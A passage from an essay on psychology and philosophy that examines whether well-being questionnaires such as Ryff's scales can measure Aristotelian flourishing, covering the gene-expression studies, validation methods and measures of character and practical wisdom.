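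The same problem may affect the 2002 study. People rated their life from 0 to 10, how often they had certain feelings, and how much they agreed with Ryff's statements, so the different formats may have caused some of the separation between the two factors. Goodman and colleagues instead put every item on one scale, from "Not like me at all" to "Very much like me", so people's habits in using that scale could have made all the scores correlate more strongly.

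The overlap with happiness also depends on the questionnaire. Margolis and colleagues wrote a five-item scale to match what philosophers mean by eudaimonia, with items such as "I have realized my creative, artistic, intellectual, or athletic potential". Its corrected correlation with pleasant and unpleasant feelings was .62, compared with .76 for Ryff's scales. Respondents still rate themselves, but the items cover attainments and leave out mood, and that alone seems to lower the overlap.

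Margolis and colleagues also explain how both sides can be partly right. Their five kinds of well-being produced one dominant factor, as Kashdan's group would expect, yet the kinds correlated differently with other traits. Open-mindedness correlated at .45 with their eudaimonia scale but only .12 with hedonic well-being. A bifactor model allows for this by treating each score as a reflection of both one general factor and a more specific one. Heintzelman describes a study by Chen and colleagues which found that both specific factors predicted other outcomes even after controlling for the general factor.

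Newer research has moved towards this kind of compromise. *The structure of well-being* reports a single underlying factor influenced by both genes and environment. Disabato and colleagues propose a hierarchy with general well-being at the top, which they call "h" by analogy with the "g" of intelligence research. Subjective, psychological and social well-being are on the level below, and specific characteristics such as purpose or pleasant feelings are at the bottom. They acknowledge that models with several factors fitted better than a single factor in every sample they review, but doubt that the extra complexity is always worthwhile. They also confine the framework to Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic populations, where most of the evidence comes from.

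So the original 2008 recommendation seems sensible. Questions about purpose and pleasant feelings clearly ask about different things, and researchers lose nothing by reporting the answers separately. Problems arise when they add up scores for purpose, growth, self-acceptance and the rest, call the total eudaimonic well-being, and assume that it must differ from happiness because it has a different name.

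### Are Ryff's six dimensions really six?

Ryff's six dimensions may overlap with each other as well as with happiness. Heintzelman reports that several teams have reproduced the six factors but others have not. In 2006, Springer and Hauser challenged the model, and Ryff and Singer defended it. If the dimensions overlap enough, a person may learn no more from six scores than from two or three.

Joshanloo and Weijers's correlations give the critics some support. In the American sample, purpose and personal growth correlated at .69, or .95 after correction. The corrected figures for Japan and Iran are .97 and .99. Self-acceptance and environmental mastery reach .94 in all three countries. Autonomy is more distinct, with a corrected correlation of .59 with growth in the American sample. Based on these correlations alone, one might keep autonomy and positive relations as separate scales, but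 merge purpose with growth and self-acceptance with mastery.

But changes over time also suggest that Ryff's dimensions measure different things. In the 20-year MIDUS data that Boylan and colleagues analysed, the gap between more and less educated people widened for personal growth and narrowed for purpose. If the two scores measured the same thing, the gaps should have changed in the same direction. This evidence is less certain because the items changed after the first round, and the new growth items may have suited graduates better than the new purpose items did. The dimensions are also related to different personality traits. Openness to experience strongly predicts personal growth, while agreeableness predicts positive relations. Ryff's dimensions are therefore worth reporting separately, but a small difference between one person's purpose and growth scores probably means nothing.

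### The gene-expression studies

In 2013 the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson and colleagues reported a biological difference between the two kinds of well-being. Such a difference would be stronger evidence that they are distinct than another correlation between questionnaires. The researchers studied a pattern of gene activity found in the immune cells of people under lasting stress. Genes that promote inflammation become more active, and genes that help fight viruses and make antibodies become less active. Since inflammation contributes to many chronic illnesses, the pattern may help explain why hardship damages health.

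Fredrickson's team took blood from healthy adults and gave them Keyes's 14-item questionnaire, scoring the three emotional items as hedonic well-being and the other eleven as eudaimonic. The analysis covered 76 people and 53 genes. People with higher hedonic scores showed more of the stress pattern in these genes and people with higher eudaimonic scores showed less, so it seemed that happiness without purpose might be unhealthy.

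Nicholas Brown and colleagues soon published a critique, objecting first that the two scores were hard to tell apart. The scores correlated at .79 in this sample, and factor analysis did not support dividing the items into three hedonic and eleven eudaimonic ones. Brown's team then split the 14 items into two groups in all 8,191 possible ways and ran the original analysis on each split. Almost any split produced a statistically significant difference in gene activity, and random numbers in place of people's answers did so only slightly less often. Other researchers later traced the main fault to a statistical test that treated the results for the 53 genes as independent, although the genes were measured in the same people and their activity tends to rise and fall together.

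The critics also found a typing error. A variable that should have been 1 for white participants and 0 for everyone else had the value 4 for one person. Correcting it reduced the estimated difference in gene activity between people with very low and very high hedonic well-being from 8.0% to 3.6%.

In *Psychological Well-Being and the Human Conserved Transcriptional Response to Adversity*, Fredrickson, Grewen and colleagues (2015) answered with two new samples and a better statistical model, which allowed for the links between genes. Among 122 new participants, higher eudaimonic scores went with less of the stress pattern (−.51), while hedonic scores showed no clear link to it (.09). In another 107 people, who completed Ryff's scales, five of the six dimensions predicted less of the stress pattern when analysed one at a time. Critics had doubted that the effects of two such similar scores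 could be separated, but Fredrickson and colleagues replied that the overlap was well within the usual statistical limits. The scores correlated at .74 in the new sample, which made the estimates less precise but still possible.

The new result was narrower than the old one because hedonic well-being no longer appeared harmful. It was also unclear which part of eudaimonic well-being mattered. In the new sample, the association came from the psychological items. When Fredrickson and colleagues pooled that sample with the original one, the association came from the social items, and the psychological items contributed almost nothing (.02).

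Brown, MacDonald and colleagues (2016), in *More Questions than Answers*, then applied the new model to the original 76 people alone, an analysis the 2015 paper had not reported. The results were the reverse of those in the new sample. Hedonic scores were clearly associated with the stress pattern (between .49 and .57), and eudaimonic scores were not significantly associated with it. Pooling the two samples had concealed this disagreement. Fredrickson and colleagues had checked whether the associations differed between the samples and found no significant difference, but a check with so few people can easily miss one.

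Brown and colleagues also repeated the analysis of the original sample many times, leaving out a different person each time. When they left out one man, the original method gave the opposite result for both kinds of well-being. The hedonic figure went from +3.6% to −8.8%, and the eudaimonic figure went from −7.3% to +5.3%. This man had chosen the lowest or highest possible answer to all 14 items, and many of his gene readings were also extreme.

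This invalidates the 2013 finding. It weakens the 2015 one less, since the man was not among the 122 new participants, and Brown and colleagues got the same figures as Fredrickson's team when they repeated the analysis of that sample. They could not reproduce the model for the 107 people who took Ryff's scales, so they did not judge it. A possible link remains between eudaimonic scores and healthier gene activity in small samples, but there is no good evidence that happiness is related to gene activity differently. Researchers trying to separate the effects of two scores that correlate at .74 or .79 have to rely on the minority of people whose scores diverge, and a sample of 76 has very few of them.

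### What a high correlation leaves open

Waterman replied to Kashdan and colleagues that it was too early in this research for such pointed criticism, but his own studies contain a better answer. He and his colleagues asked people to rate how much they enjoyed various activities and how far each activity expressed who they were. The two ratings correlated between .83 and .87, high enough for many researchers to call them the same thing. Yet about four fifths of the highly expressive activities were also highly enjoyable, while only about a third of the highly enjoyable ones were highly expressive. A keen violinist, for example, may enjoy both playing and a hot bath, but only the playing expresses who she is. This is roughly what Aristotle would predict, since he thought excellent activity brings pleasure but so do many other things.

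Some people score high on one kind of well-being and low on the other, which an overall correlation doesn't show. Keyes and colleagues compared people in the top and bottom thirds on each kind. Of the group differences that personality and background could explain, 92% were between people who were high on both and people who were low on both, and 7% were between the two mixed groups. People with high eudaimonic and low happiness scores were younger, better educated and more open to experience than people with the opposite pattern. They may be students and young parents who are working hard at something worthwhile but not enjoying it much yet.

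A correlation also does not depend on average levels. If the purpose score of every pupil in a school fell by ten points while their happiness scores stayed the same, the correlation between the two would not change. So even a correlation of .98 from a single survey cannot show that the two traits will rise and fall together.

But the overlap is a serious problem for anyone who uses the scores. Suppose a charity runs a mentoring scheme for unemployed men, and after six months their scores for both purpose and happiness have gone up. The men may have found a purpose and become happier as a result. Or they may just be in a better mood, which can raise a eudaimonic score by itself. Heintzelman cites experiments in which putting people in a good mood made them rate their lives as more meaningful. The men may also want to please the charity. Margolis and colleagues found that a tendency to give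 socially desirable answers correlated at about .5 with both Ryff's scales and hedonic well-being.

The charity cannot choose between these explanations by adding more questions of the same kind. Goodman and colleagues note that nearly all research on this subject uses general self-report questionnaires, and that observing behaviour might distinguish kinds of well-being that questionnaires do not. If the men have found a purpose, some of them should have enrolled on a course, kept up their training on days when they did not feel like it, or started helping someone else find work.

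## The objection that questionnaires measure states and not excellent activity

The charity could learn more about its mentoring scheme by watching what the men do. Many philosophers and some psychologists have a more basic doubt about whether self-reports can measure flourishing in Aristotle's sense at all. They give at least five arguments, which people often treat as one even though they rest on different premises.

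Suppose Nadia is a nurse on a stroke ward who knows her job, tells patients the truth and reports her own mistakes. Victor takes retired people's savings for an investment fund that does not exist, sends them forged statements and lives on the money. Both are cheerful, busy and popular, and they give identical answers on Ryff's scales, averaging 5.5 on the six-point version. Both report that they have a sense of direction and purpose, manage many responsibilities well, enjoy talking with family and friends, and see life as a process of learning and growth. Aristotle could regard Nadia as flourishing, given reasonable luck, but not Victor.

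### A score is not an activity

The simplest argument is about what kind of thing flourishing is:

1. Flourishing is activity. People flourish by living and acting well.
2. A questionnaire score records a condition, such as a feeling or a belief about oneself.
3. Therefore a questionnaire score does not measure flourishing.

The first premise, that flourishing is an activity, is Aristotle's, and many modern writers share it. The philosopher Lorraine Besser contrasts theories that treat well-being as something we experience with eudaimonism, which treats it as an active process. Symons and VanderWeele quote this contrast with approval. On the same premise, they object to the "capabilities approach" of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which assesses lives by what people are free to do and be, because someone may have every opportunity to act well and take none. *Can a Theory of Human Flourishing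 be Formulated?* (Fowers, Novak and colleagues, 2024) defines flourishing as a lifelong and imperfect pursuit of good living through virtuous action. The psychologists Ryan and Martela also treat happiness and vitality as by-products of a way of living.

But the conclusion doesn't follow. A patient's report of how many glasses of wine they drink each week is evidence about their drinking, even though it is only words. The argument shows only that a score is not itself flourishing, which psychologists can accept. Whether a score can be evidence of flourishing depends on what the score is about.

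Alexandrova and Haybron (2016), in *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, note that well-being questionnaires contain questions about feelings ("How anxious do you feel?"), judgments ("Is your life going well according to your priorities?") and perceptions of important facts ("Do you feel in control of your circumstances?"). Much of the dispute about eudaimonic scales depends on a related distinction between using an answer to learn the respondent's state of mind and using it as evidence of a fact outside their mind. A sincere answer nearly settles what the respondent's state of mind is, but it can be false about outside facts.

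A good test of whether an answer reports a state or an activity is to ask what would show it to be wrong. If Nadia says that she gave every patient the right dose last week, the ward's records could show that she is wrong, but they couldn't if she says only that she feels capable at work.

The same question can be used to measure a feeling or to establish a fact. A psychologist who studies stress may ask whether tenants feel in control because the feeling affects their health, while a housing officer may ask it to find out whether the landlord lets tenants make any decisions. Psychologists have rarely said which use they intend for eudaimonic items, but Margolis, Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2022) do so in *Measuring eudaimonic and non-eudaimonic goods in the pursuit of the good life*. They intend their five-item Riverside Eudaimonia Scale to record attainments, and they point out that researchers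 often accept students' own reports of their grade averages without asking for transcripts.

The argument from activity therefore succeeds against anyone who presents a score for feelings as a score for flourishing, as someone would by using the need satisfaction scale alone to measure flourishing. It fails against a scale that uses people's reports as evidence of what they do. Critics of such a scale have to show instead that people get the facts wrong or that the items concern the wrong facts. Fowers and his colleagues call self-reports useful and valid despite their limitations, and ask researchers to add evidence that other people can observe.

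### People can be wrong about their friends and their work

Good friendships and good work are part of a flourishing life, or at least conditions for it. A person can sincerely but mistakenly believe that they have both. Because a questionnaire records what people believe, two people can give the same answers even if only one of them has good friendships and good work.

Kristjánsson (2016), in *Recent work on flourishing as the aim of education*, explains why this matters more for objective theories of well-being than for subjective ones. If well-being is subjective, a person's reports settle how well they are doing, provided that they deceive neither others nor themselves. If it is objective, it depends on facts about a life to which the person "may or may not be privy". For example, Nadia and Victor both say that they have warm and trusting relationships, but only Nadia is right. Her colleagues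 cover her shifts and tell her when she is wrong, while Victor's closest friend has been recording their conversations for the police.

Mistakes can also lower a score. Fowers and colleagues observe that someone may feel like an outsider in a group whose other members all consider them part of it. Kristjánsson cites work by the philosopher Daniel Haybron suggesting that people can badly deceive themselves even about their own subjective well-being.

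The argument is valid, but it shows only that error is possible, not how common it is. Researchers can compare a sample of students' claims about their grade averages with their transcripts, learn how much students exaggerate, and allow for it. For friendship, they can at least ask the friend. Wisdom has no equivalent of a transcript, and Margolis and colleagues concede that someone might agree with their item "I know what is really important in life" out of "sophomoric self-assurance".

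Defenders of the scales can reply that felt purpose and felt friendship are fair proxies for actual purpose and friendship. The philosopher of education Harry Brighouse holds that high reported well-being can count as evidence that a student is flourishing, and Kristjánsson accepts this as a rough guide. Aristotle's view that excellent activity brings its own pleasure gives Kristjánsson a reason to accept it, but Aristotle would not have inferred flourishing from satisfaction.

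Like need scores, people's ratings of their own friendships are a better proxy for groups than for individuals. If a hospital surveys 500 nurses, some will overrate their friendships and others will underrate them, so the errors partly cancel. The average becomes misleading when the errors all go in the same direction. If a day of team-building made everyone feel closer but no more willing to cover a colleague's shift, the average would rise even though the friendships hadn't changed.

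### A purpose can be a bad one

Victor was wrong about his friend, but he need not be wrong about anything for his score to mislead. The next argument allows that every answer is true:

1. A flourishing person pursues ends that are worth pursuing.
2. The items concern whether respondents have a purpose, develop and manage their affairs, and not whether the purpose is worth having.
3. Someone with a bad purpose can therefore truthfully give the highest answers.
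4. So a high score does not show that a person is flourishing.

Victor has a sense of direction. He has also grown, since his early forgeries were clumsy and his recent ones have fooled an auditor. He manages more responsibilities than most honest people because he has to remember what he told each client. He can report all of this truthfully, so even a perfect lie detector would not lower his score.

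Fowers builds the first premise into the definition of eudaimonia, which on his reading of Aristotle consists in pursuing ends "that are choiceworthy for human beings". Julia Annas, a scholar of ancient philosophy, thinks that a person cannot have well-being without virtue. Haybron (2016), in *The Philosophical Basis of Eudaimonic Psychology*, distinguishes moral virtues, such as justice and beneficence, from nonmoral ones, such as wit, persistence and resourcefulness. People can exercise the nonmoral ones in immoral projects, and admiration may then no longer be the right response. Aristotelians value both kinds, so Victor has some real excellences, and Ryff's items on mastery and growth register them. But he lacks justice, which no item on the scales covers.

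Margolis and colleagues have some evidence on whether contented wrongdoers are too rare to matter. In their study, 504 adults, most of them British, completed the Riverside scale and rated themselves on three unpleasant traits. The researchers expected all three traits to go with lower eudaimonia scores, but only psychopathy, which involves callousness and a lack of remorse, did. Narcissism and Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others, were unrelated to the scores. The evidence is limited, because the study measured traits rather than deeds and did so with twelve self-report items, and a skilled manipulator might not admit to manipulation. But it gives no reason to think that the Riverside scale would give Victor a low score.

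Some psychologists reply that researchers should not dictate which lives are good. People in a free society disagree about this, and Symons and VanderWeele themselves acknowledge that a government aiming at flourishing in Aristotle's full sense might coerce people. The worry is reasonable, but the existing scales are not neutral either. Someone who farms as their grandparents did, and sees no reason to change, loses points on personal growth. Fowers and colleagues argue that any account of flourishing involves values as well as facts, so researchers can only choose whether to state their values.

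A modest standard would be enough to exclude Victor's purpose. Researchers could decline to count purposes that people can achieve only by seriously wronging others, without judging whether nursing is better than pottery. Those who don't want to apply even that standard can accurately report that Victor has a strong sense of purpose without calling it flourishing.

A more radical reply is that Aristotle was wrong to think that virtue is part of what is good *for the virtuous person*. Margolis and colleagues left moral goods out of their scale partly because they consider it contentious to count moral attainment as a dimension of personal well-being. They take well-being to mean that things go well for you in particular. On this view, Victor is a bad man whose life is going well, and he should get the same score as Nadia.

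Some eudaimonist theories differ from Aristotle's. Haybron (2008), in *Happiness, the self and human flourishing*, bases well-being on fulfilling one's own self, which consists partly in authentic happiness. In the 2016 chapter, Haybron treats Aristotle's theory as the best-known member of a family that also includes John Stuart Mill's. These theories all place well-being in fulfilling one's nature, but they differ on how much virtue this requires, whether it means exercising capacities or reaching goals, and whether the standard comes from the individual or the human species. Haybron also argues that eudaimonic measures are worth having whichever theory of well-being is true, since nearly everyone cares about relationships, meaning and using their abilities.

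I would not expect this disagreement to be settled soon.

A researcher who agrees with Margolis and colleagues can accept Victor's score as it stands, but cannot then cite Aristotle as the authority for what the score means.

### Judging one's own virtue takes virtue

An obvious fix is to add questions about character, as Diener and VanderWeele did. Suppose Nadia and Victor both mark 6 on the seven-point scale for Diener's item "I am a good person and live a good life." Victor thinks his clients are greedy and would have lost their money anyway, and he sends a cheque to a children's hospital every Christmas. Nadia remembers snapping at a confused patient at the end of a double shift.

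The problem is the same as with VanderWeele's character items. People need practical wisdom and honesty to see their own faults, so those who lack these virtues tend to rate themselves too highly, while conscientious people mark themselves down. Virtue scores may therefore not reflect people's actual virtue, or may even be lower in more virtuous people.

Margolis and colleagues met this problem when writing the Riverside scale. They wanted to cover wisdom but rejected the item "I am wise" because they expected paradoxical answers, and they doubt that people can validly report how morally good they are in general. In a second sample of 303 adults, they measured the tendency to present oneself favourably, using items such as "I never regret my decisions". This tendency correlated more strongly with the Riverside scale than with a companion scale on wealth, beauty, status and sex, so people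 may care more about appearing fulfilled than about appearing rich. Controlling for the tendency lowered the Riverside scale's correlation with Ryff's scale from .91 to .70, and its correlation with life satisfaction from .73 to .58. Flattering self-descriptions therefore explain some, but not most, of the agreement between the scores. These correlations do not show whether the people with the worst characters flatter themselves most, which is the argument's central claim.

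Aristotle's view complicates the claim that good people underrate themselves. In Book IV of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he describes vain people, who think they deserve more than they do, and small-souled people, who think they deserve less, and he considers both faulty. The person of great virtue judges their own worth correctly. Such a person would rightly give themselves a high mark on a questionnaire, but a vain person would give themselves the same mark, so a researcher could not distinguish the two by their scores.

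Victor can score high by answering truthfully on self-report scales that leave character out, as those of Ryff, Waterman, and Chen and colleagues do. Adding questions about character would make his score depend on his honesty and insight. He could lie even about a particular act, such as whether he repaid a debt last month. People who know him may be less biased in his favour than he is, but his neighbours think he is charming and might also rate him too highly.

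### Self-realization and citizenship

Critics also argue that the scales measure a modern, individualist ideal. Aristotle presents his inquiry into the human good as part of political science. In the *Politics* he calls human beings political animals, says that happiness is the same for the individual and the city, and says that laws do much to form character. The questionnaires, by contrast, score people individually, often on how far they have realized their own potential and follow their own standards.

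Symons and VanderWeele make this objection to Ryff and Singer. They think that combining Aristotle with liberal thinkers such as Mill and Bertrand Russell produces something that no longer clearly resembles Aristotle. Kristjánsson likewise stresses that the good life is a political matter for Aristotle, because people need good government and a just constitution to flourish. Aristotle also warned against excessive inequality. Fowers counts justice and social harmony as constituents of eudaimonia, and a person can't have these without other people.

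Suppose Nadia reports missed doses even though her managers press her to keep quiet, and Victor refuses to keep proper accounts even though his bookkeeper begs him to. Both would score high on Ryff's autonomy scale, because both resist social pressure and judge themselves by their own standards. The scale doesn't measure how they have treated their fellow citizens, which an Aristotelian would want to know.

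The objection is strongest against Waterman's questionnaire, which has no items on relationships. Keyes's social items concern more than the individual, but someone can feel at home in a town without doing anything for it.

Ryff answers part of this objection well. The six dimensions come mainly from other psychologists, and Ryff describes Aristotle's contribution as "distant" and denies that the model is the best or only credible way to study flourishing. Departing from Aristotle does not make a scale built on Jung, Erikson and Rogers defective. But this answer defends the scales, not the claim that they measure Aristotle's idea of flourishing. Symons and VanderWeele ask for little more than Ryff concedes, since they are content for psychologists to take inspiration from Aristotle if they are open about the differences.

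Aristotle's civic ideal has weaknesses too. He relied on the city to form good characters, but cities can be unjust, and his own excluded women and slaves from citizenship. A nurse who reports her managers needs some of the independence that Ryff's scale measures. A measure of flourishing should therefore keep autonomy, but we learn little about a person from a high autonomy score unless we also know what they do with that autonomy.

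### How the instruments meet the five requirements

The table compares the main instruments against the five requirements drawn from Aristotle. An entry means only that the items offer some evidence on that point, if respondents are truthful and well informed. "Own verdict" means the respondent's opinion is the only standard of good performance.

| Instrument | Activity | Done well | Judgment and motive | Over time | Life with others |
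|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryff's scales | A few items | Own verdict | Little | Some items look back over life; MIDUS repeats them | Warmth and trust, little on conduct |
| Waterman's questionnaire | Effort and involvement | Own verdict | Wanting activities to serve worthwhile purposes | Single occasion in most studies | None |
| Need satisfaction and frustration scale | None | Feeling capable | Acting willingly, for good or bad reasons | Current experience | Feeling close to others |
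| HEMA | Aims in acting | None | Motives, but not judgment | Typical approach | None |
| Aspiration Index | Goals attained | Own verdict | Goals, but not the reasons for them | Repeated after a year by Niemiec and colleagues | Relationships and community |
| Mental Health Continuum | Little | Own verdict | None | Past month | Belonging and views of society |
| Diener's Flourishing Scale | Contributing to others' happiness | Own verdict | Being a good person | General statement | Contribution, support and respect |
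| PERMA-Profiler | Engagement and accomplishment | Own verdict | None | General statement | Quality of one's relationships |
| VanderWeele's index | Promoting good | Own verdict | Two items meant to cover the virtues | Yearly in the Global Flourishing Study | Contentment with relationships |
| Riverside Eudaimonia Scale | Potential realized | Own verdict | Knowing what is important | General statement | Quality of one's relationships |

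The instruments differ most on motive and on life with others. HEMA is the most informative about why people act, while Diener's scale and VanderWeele's index at least mention doing good. By combining them, a researcher could cover four of the requirements to some degree.

Combining the questionnaires would not show whether people do things well, as Aristotle requires, because none of them has a standard of good performance other than the respondent's own opinion. Rewriting the items cannot supply one. If Nadia and Victor both say they are excellent at their work, a researcher has to check by looking at the work or asking someone who has seen it.

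### What validation can establish

Psychologists often answer critics by pointing out that they have validated their scales. They usually do this through construct validation, which checks whether scores behave as they should if they reflect what researchers set out to measure. Alexandrova and Haybron describe three stages, in which researchers define the construct, choose the questions and scoring, and then test the result. Researchers call a scale valid if a plausible theory inspired it, if people's answers fit together as expected (usually checked by factor analysis), and if the scores agree with other knowledge about the construct.

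For example, Diener and colleagues found in 1985 that a single factor accounted for 66% of the variation in answers to their five-item Satisfaction with Life Scale. Scores on the scale also correlated with other measures of satisfaction. Among 53 elderly people in Illinois, the scores had a correlation of .43, adequate by the standards of the field, with interview ratings of how active the people remained and how far they directed their own learning.

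Alexandrova and Haybron think the logic is sound. Physicists refined their concept of temperature and their thermometers in a similar way, using each to correct the other. The method assumes that data may lead us to revise a theory of well-being. Philosophers who believe that no survey could count for or against a theory of the human good will not accept a measure on these grounds.

Alexandrova and Haybron argue that, in practice, researchers avoid theory and rely too heavily on statistics. Nearly everything correlates with well-being, so a scale can easily show "plausible" correlations. Two scales might both correlate with money, friendship, health and work, but one more strongly with money and the other more strongly with friendship. Both could pass as valid, and no statistical test would show which is better.

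Ratings of life as a whole correlate more strongly with material prosperity, while measures of feeling correlate more strongly with being treated with respect, having friends to count on and doing what one does best. Some researchers prefer the life ratings because they correlate better with income and good government. That is a reason to prefer them only if income and good government matter more to well-being than respect and friendship do, which the correlations cannot establish.

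Avoiding theory can also lead researchers to put the wrong items on a scale. The developers of PANAS, a popular mood questionnaire, started with a long list of English mood words and shortened it until extra words made little difference to the results. The final list includes "alert" and "attentive" but not joy, sadness or serenity, which seem far more important to a happy life.

Alexandrova and Haybron propose a further condition, "normative validity", which requires a measure to respect what is important about its construct. They suggest that validation articles should discuss this at least briefly, and that it should count against a measure if no theory of well-being gives its construct any importance. Similarly, Fowers and colleagues call it a category mistake to answer theoretical or cultural questions with psychometric results.

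Alexandrova and Haybron chose examples from research on satisfaction and mood, but their criticism also applies to eudaimonic scales. The charge of avoiding theory applies less to Ryff than to most, because she started from definitions. But no test that only compares answers with other answers can distinguish Nadia from Victor. Ryff also judges a scale's quality partly by how widely it has been used. Wide use makes results easier to compare, but Victor would have passed in all of those studies.

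Establishing normative validity would require deciding why purpose matters. If it matters because a sense of direction keeps people healthy and hopeful, Ryff's purpose items may be adequate, and Victor's high score is not a problem for them. But if purpose matters because a good life serves worthwhile ends, the items miss what is most important, which is whether a person's ends are worthwhile.

Baril (2021), in *The challenge of measuring well-being as philosophers conceive of it*, is more hopeful about existing scales. Baril proposes that philosophers can use them to measure well-being as they themselves understand it, and explains how they could use Ryff's scales to assess how far a person has realized a supposed basic good. This is a narrower task than measuring flourishing as a whole. A philosopher who thinks friendship is such a good could use the items on positive relations as evidence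 of it and ignore the other five dimensions.

How well this works depends on what the philosopher means by friendship. One of Ryff's items concerns mutual trust, and both Nadia and Victor agree with it. Most of Victor's friends do trust him, which is why they gave him their savings. If friendship requires only that people trust and enjoy one another, the item is reasonable evidence that he has it. But in Aristotle's best kind of friendship, each person also wishes the other well for the other's own sake. A researcher would have to find out what happened to the money to judge whether Victor wishes his friends well in this way.

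## Measuring character, practical wisdom and conduct

A researcher who wants to find out what happened to the money needs evidence other than Victor's opinion of himself. Psychologists have tried to get such evidence by testing people's moral judgment, collecting reports of what they did on particular days, questioning people who know them and watching them act. These methods cost more than an ordinary questionnaire, and each has its own errors.

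### Questionnaires about character

The best-known instrument for measuring character, the Values in Action Inventory of Strengths (VIA), relies on self-reports. It uses a classification that Christopher Peterson and Martin Seligman published in 2004, which groups 24 strengths, such as gratitude, forgiveness and self-regulation, under six virtues: wisdom, courage, humanity, justice, temperance and transcendence. Peterson and Seligman chose the strengths partly because many cultures, past and present, have valued them. Unlike Ryff's scales, the VIA includes justice.

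Aristotelians have criticised the VIA mainly for what it omits. It asks respondents how they typically behave, but it doesn't check their behaviour or separately score the feelings, reasoning and motives behind it. *Good Character at College* repeats an example from earlier critics, in which a self-disciplined criminal and Mother Teresa could both score high on self-regulation. The VIA also treats more of each strength as better, but Aristotle thought people can go wrong through excess as well as deficiency. There is some evidence, for example, that forgiveness can prolong abuse in a relationship.

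A questionnaire could allow for this by measuring excess separately. One set of items could cover telling the truth, and another could cover telling it regardless of the harm. People who score high on the first set and low on the second would count as honest, while those who score high on both might tell a violent man where his wife is hiding. Some researchers now build measures of single traits from Aristotle's theory. *Virtue in Measurement* (McManus, 2025) does this for conscientiousness.

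Practical wisdom is harder to add. When honesty and kindness conflict, a person has to judge which matters more in that situation. Defenders of the VIA argue that three of its strengths (prudence, perspective and judgment) together do this. McLoughlin, Thoma and Kristjánsson (2025), in *Was Aristotle right about moral decision-making?*, object that these three can conflict too, so the person would still need a way to judge between them.

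Researchers often use much shorter measures of character. Dorota Weziak-Bialowolska, who studies the links between character and health, told the Harvard Gazette (2022) that her team used five self-ratings, including VanderWeele's statement about always promoting good. *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person's Overall Moral Goodness* (Sun and Schwitzgebel, 2025) describes how inaccurate such ratings can be. In a 2014 study, prisoners rated themselves above the average member of the community on honesty, kindness, trustworthiness and every other prosocial trait except obeying the law. In another study, job applicants who completed a personality questionnaire as part of their application scored 0.50 standard deviations higher on sincerity, and 0.86 higher on fairness, than people who completed it for research. A character score that is useful in anonymous research may therefore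 be misleading when the result has consequences for the person being assessed.

### Testing practical wisdom

Researchers can rely less on self-description if they ask questions with right and wrong answers. McLoughlin and colleagues did this for part of their Short Phronesis Measure, which takes 15 to 20 minutes. They started from four parts of practical wisdom that philosophers have found in Aristotle. They wrote 189 items with help from ChatGPT and gave them to 1,998 British adults. They kept the 107 items that formed ten reliable components and tested them on about 1,000 more people in Britain and another 1,000 in the United States.

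| Part of practical wisdom | Components | What respondents do | Correlation with self-rated character strengths (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral perception | Identifying virtues; recognising which choices affect one's character; recognising which do not | Answer questions that have right answers | −.02 to .03 |
| Moral emotion | Regulating emotions; feeling bad about wrong acts; feeling good about right ones | Rate how they would react | .23 to .30 |
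| Moral identity | Aspiring to be a good person; tying self-respect to one's values | Agree or disagree with statements about themselves | .32 (self-respect only) |
| Moral adjudication | Deliberating; integrating thoughts, feelings and beliefs | Agree or disagree with statements about how they decide | .15 to .39 |

In one perception item, respondents imagine finding a wallet that contains a lot of cash and the owner's identification. They pick the two most relevant traits from honesty, humour, practicality and resilience. The correct answers are honesty and practicality.

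Only 23 of the 107 items have right answers, and scores on those items were almost unrelated to flourishing. McLoughlin and colleagues measured flourishing with a questionnaire on six areas of life, including health, relationships and character. In the British sample, the perception components' correlations with these areas ranged from −.04 to .05. Most of the other components correlated more strongly, and all ten components together predicted most areas of flourishing two months later.

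However, people describe themselves in both the components that did better and the flourishing questionnaire, so a flattering self-image would raise both scores. The prediction over time also looks weaker after accounting for how people were doing at the start. Emotional health in the first survey explained 47% of the variation in emotional health two months later, and adding all ten components raised this to 51%.

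The items with right answers may still be more trustworthy. People who did better on them tended to score lower on psychopathy (correlations of −.10 to −.25), whereas people who said they aspired to be good tended to be slightly more narcissistic (.16). Perhaps most adults can see that a lost wallet raises a question of honesty, so recognizing this does little to distinguish people who live well.

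McLoughlin and colleagues expected the ten components to group under the four parts, but in the British sample their statistical model did not reach a solution, even after they loosened it. The new test therefore provides no evidence for the four-part theory, which an earlier 45-minute test had supported, but the result does not refute the theory either. In *Practical wisdom in medicine*, Kaldjian, Kristjánsson and McLoughlin still defend practical wisdom as a single virtue with many dimensions.

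A more serious gap concerns decisions. The first version of the test included 22 dilemmas in which respondents chose a point on a seven-point scale between two considerations. The researchers tried scoring the answers in three ways: counting the midpoint as correct, counting the point whose choosers had the highest flourishing scores as correct, and giving more points for more prosocial answers. None of the ten final components consists of these choices.

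It is hard to write an answer key for practical wisdom. Scoring a fixed midpoint as correct conflicts with Aristotle's view that the right amount varies from person to person; he said that Milo the wrestler needs more food than a beginner. Choosing the correct answers based on how flourishing people respond would build a link between wisdom and flourishing into the scores. The finished test therefore covers how people say they make decisions, and researchers need another measure to find out whether they decide well.

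### Reports of particular days

Someone who agrees with the statement that they gather all the details before judging is summing up years of behaviour. People can answer more accurately about a single day, so researchers can send them a short questionnaire each evening asking whether they helped a colleague, lost their temper or broke a promise.

Repeated answers also give some idea of how steady a person is. Suppose Omar and Lena rate how much they helped others on eight working days, from 1 to 7. Omar answers 4 every time, while Lena alternates between 1 and 7. Both average 4, but the standard deviation of their answers is 0 for Omar and about 3 for Lena. Omar seems closer to the settled character that Aristotle required, although Lena's low scores may come from days when she worked alone and had nobody to help.

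*Daily eudaimonic well-being as a predictor of daily performance* applies the same calculation to employees' feelings of well-being at eight points in time. The researchers also asked each employee's supervisor how much the employee helped others, for instance by doing the work of absent colleagues. An employee's flattering self-image therefore cannot raise both the well-being score and the rating of conduct.

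Without a supervisor or another witness, daily reports still rely on what people say about themselves. The psychologist Jessie Sun compared how people thought they had behaved with unobtrusive audio recordings of their everyday lives, using 2,519 observations of 217 people. In a 2021 talk, listed on World Wide's *Topic* page on moral character, Sun reported that when people think they are being kind rather than rude, listeners do not necessarily agree. Asking about a shorter period removes errors of memory, but people can misjudge how they are treating someone even at the time.

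### What other people see

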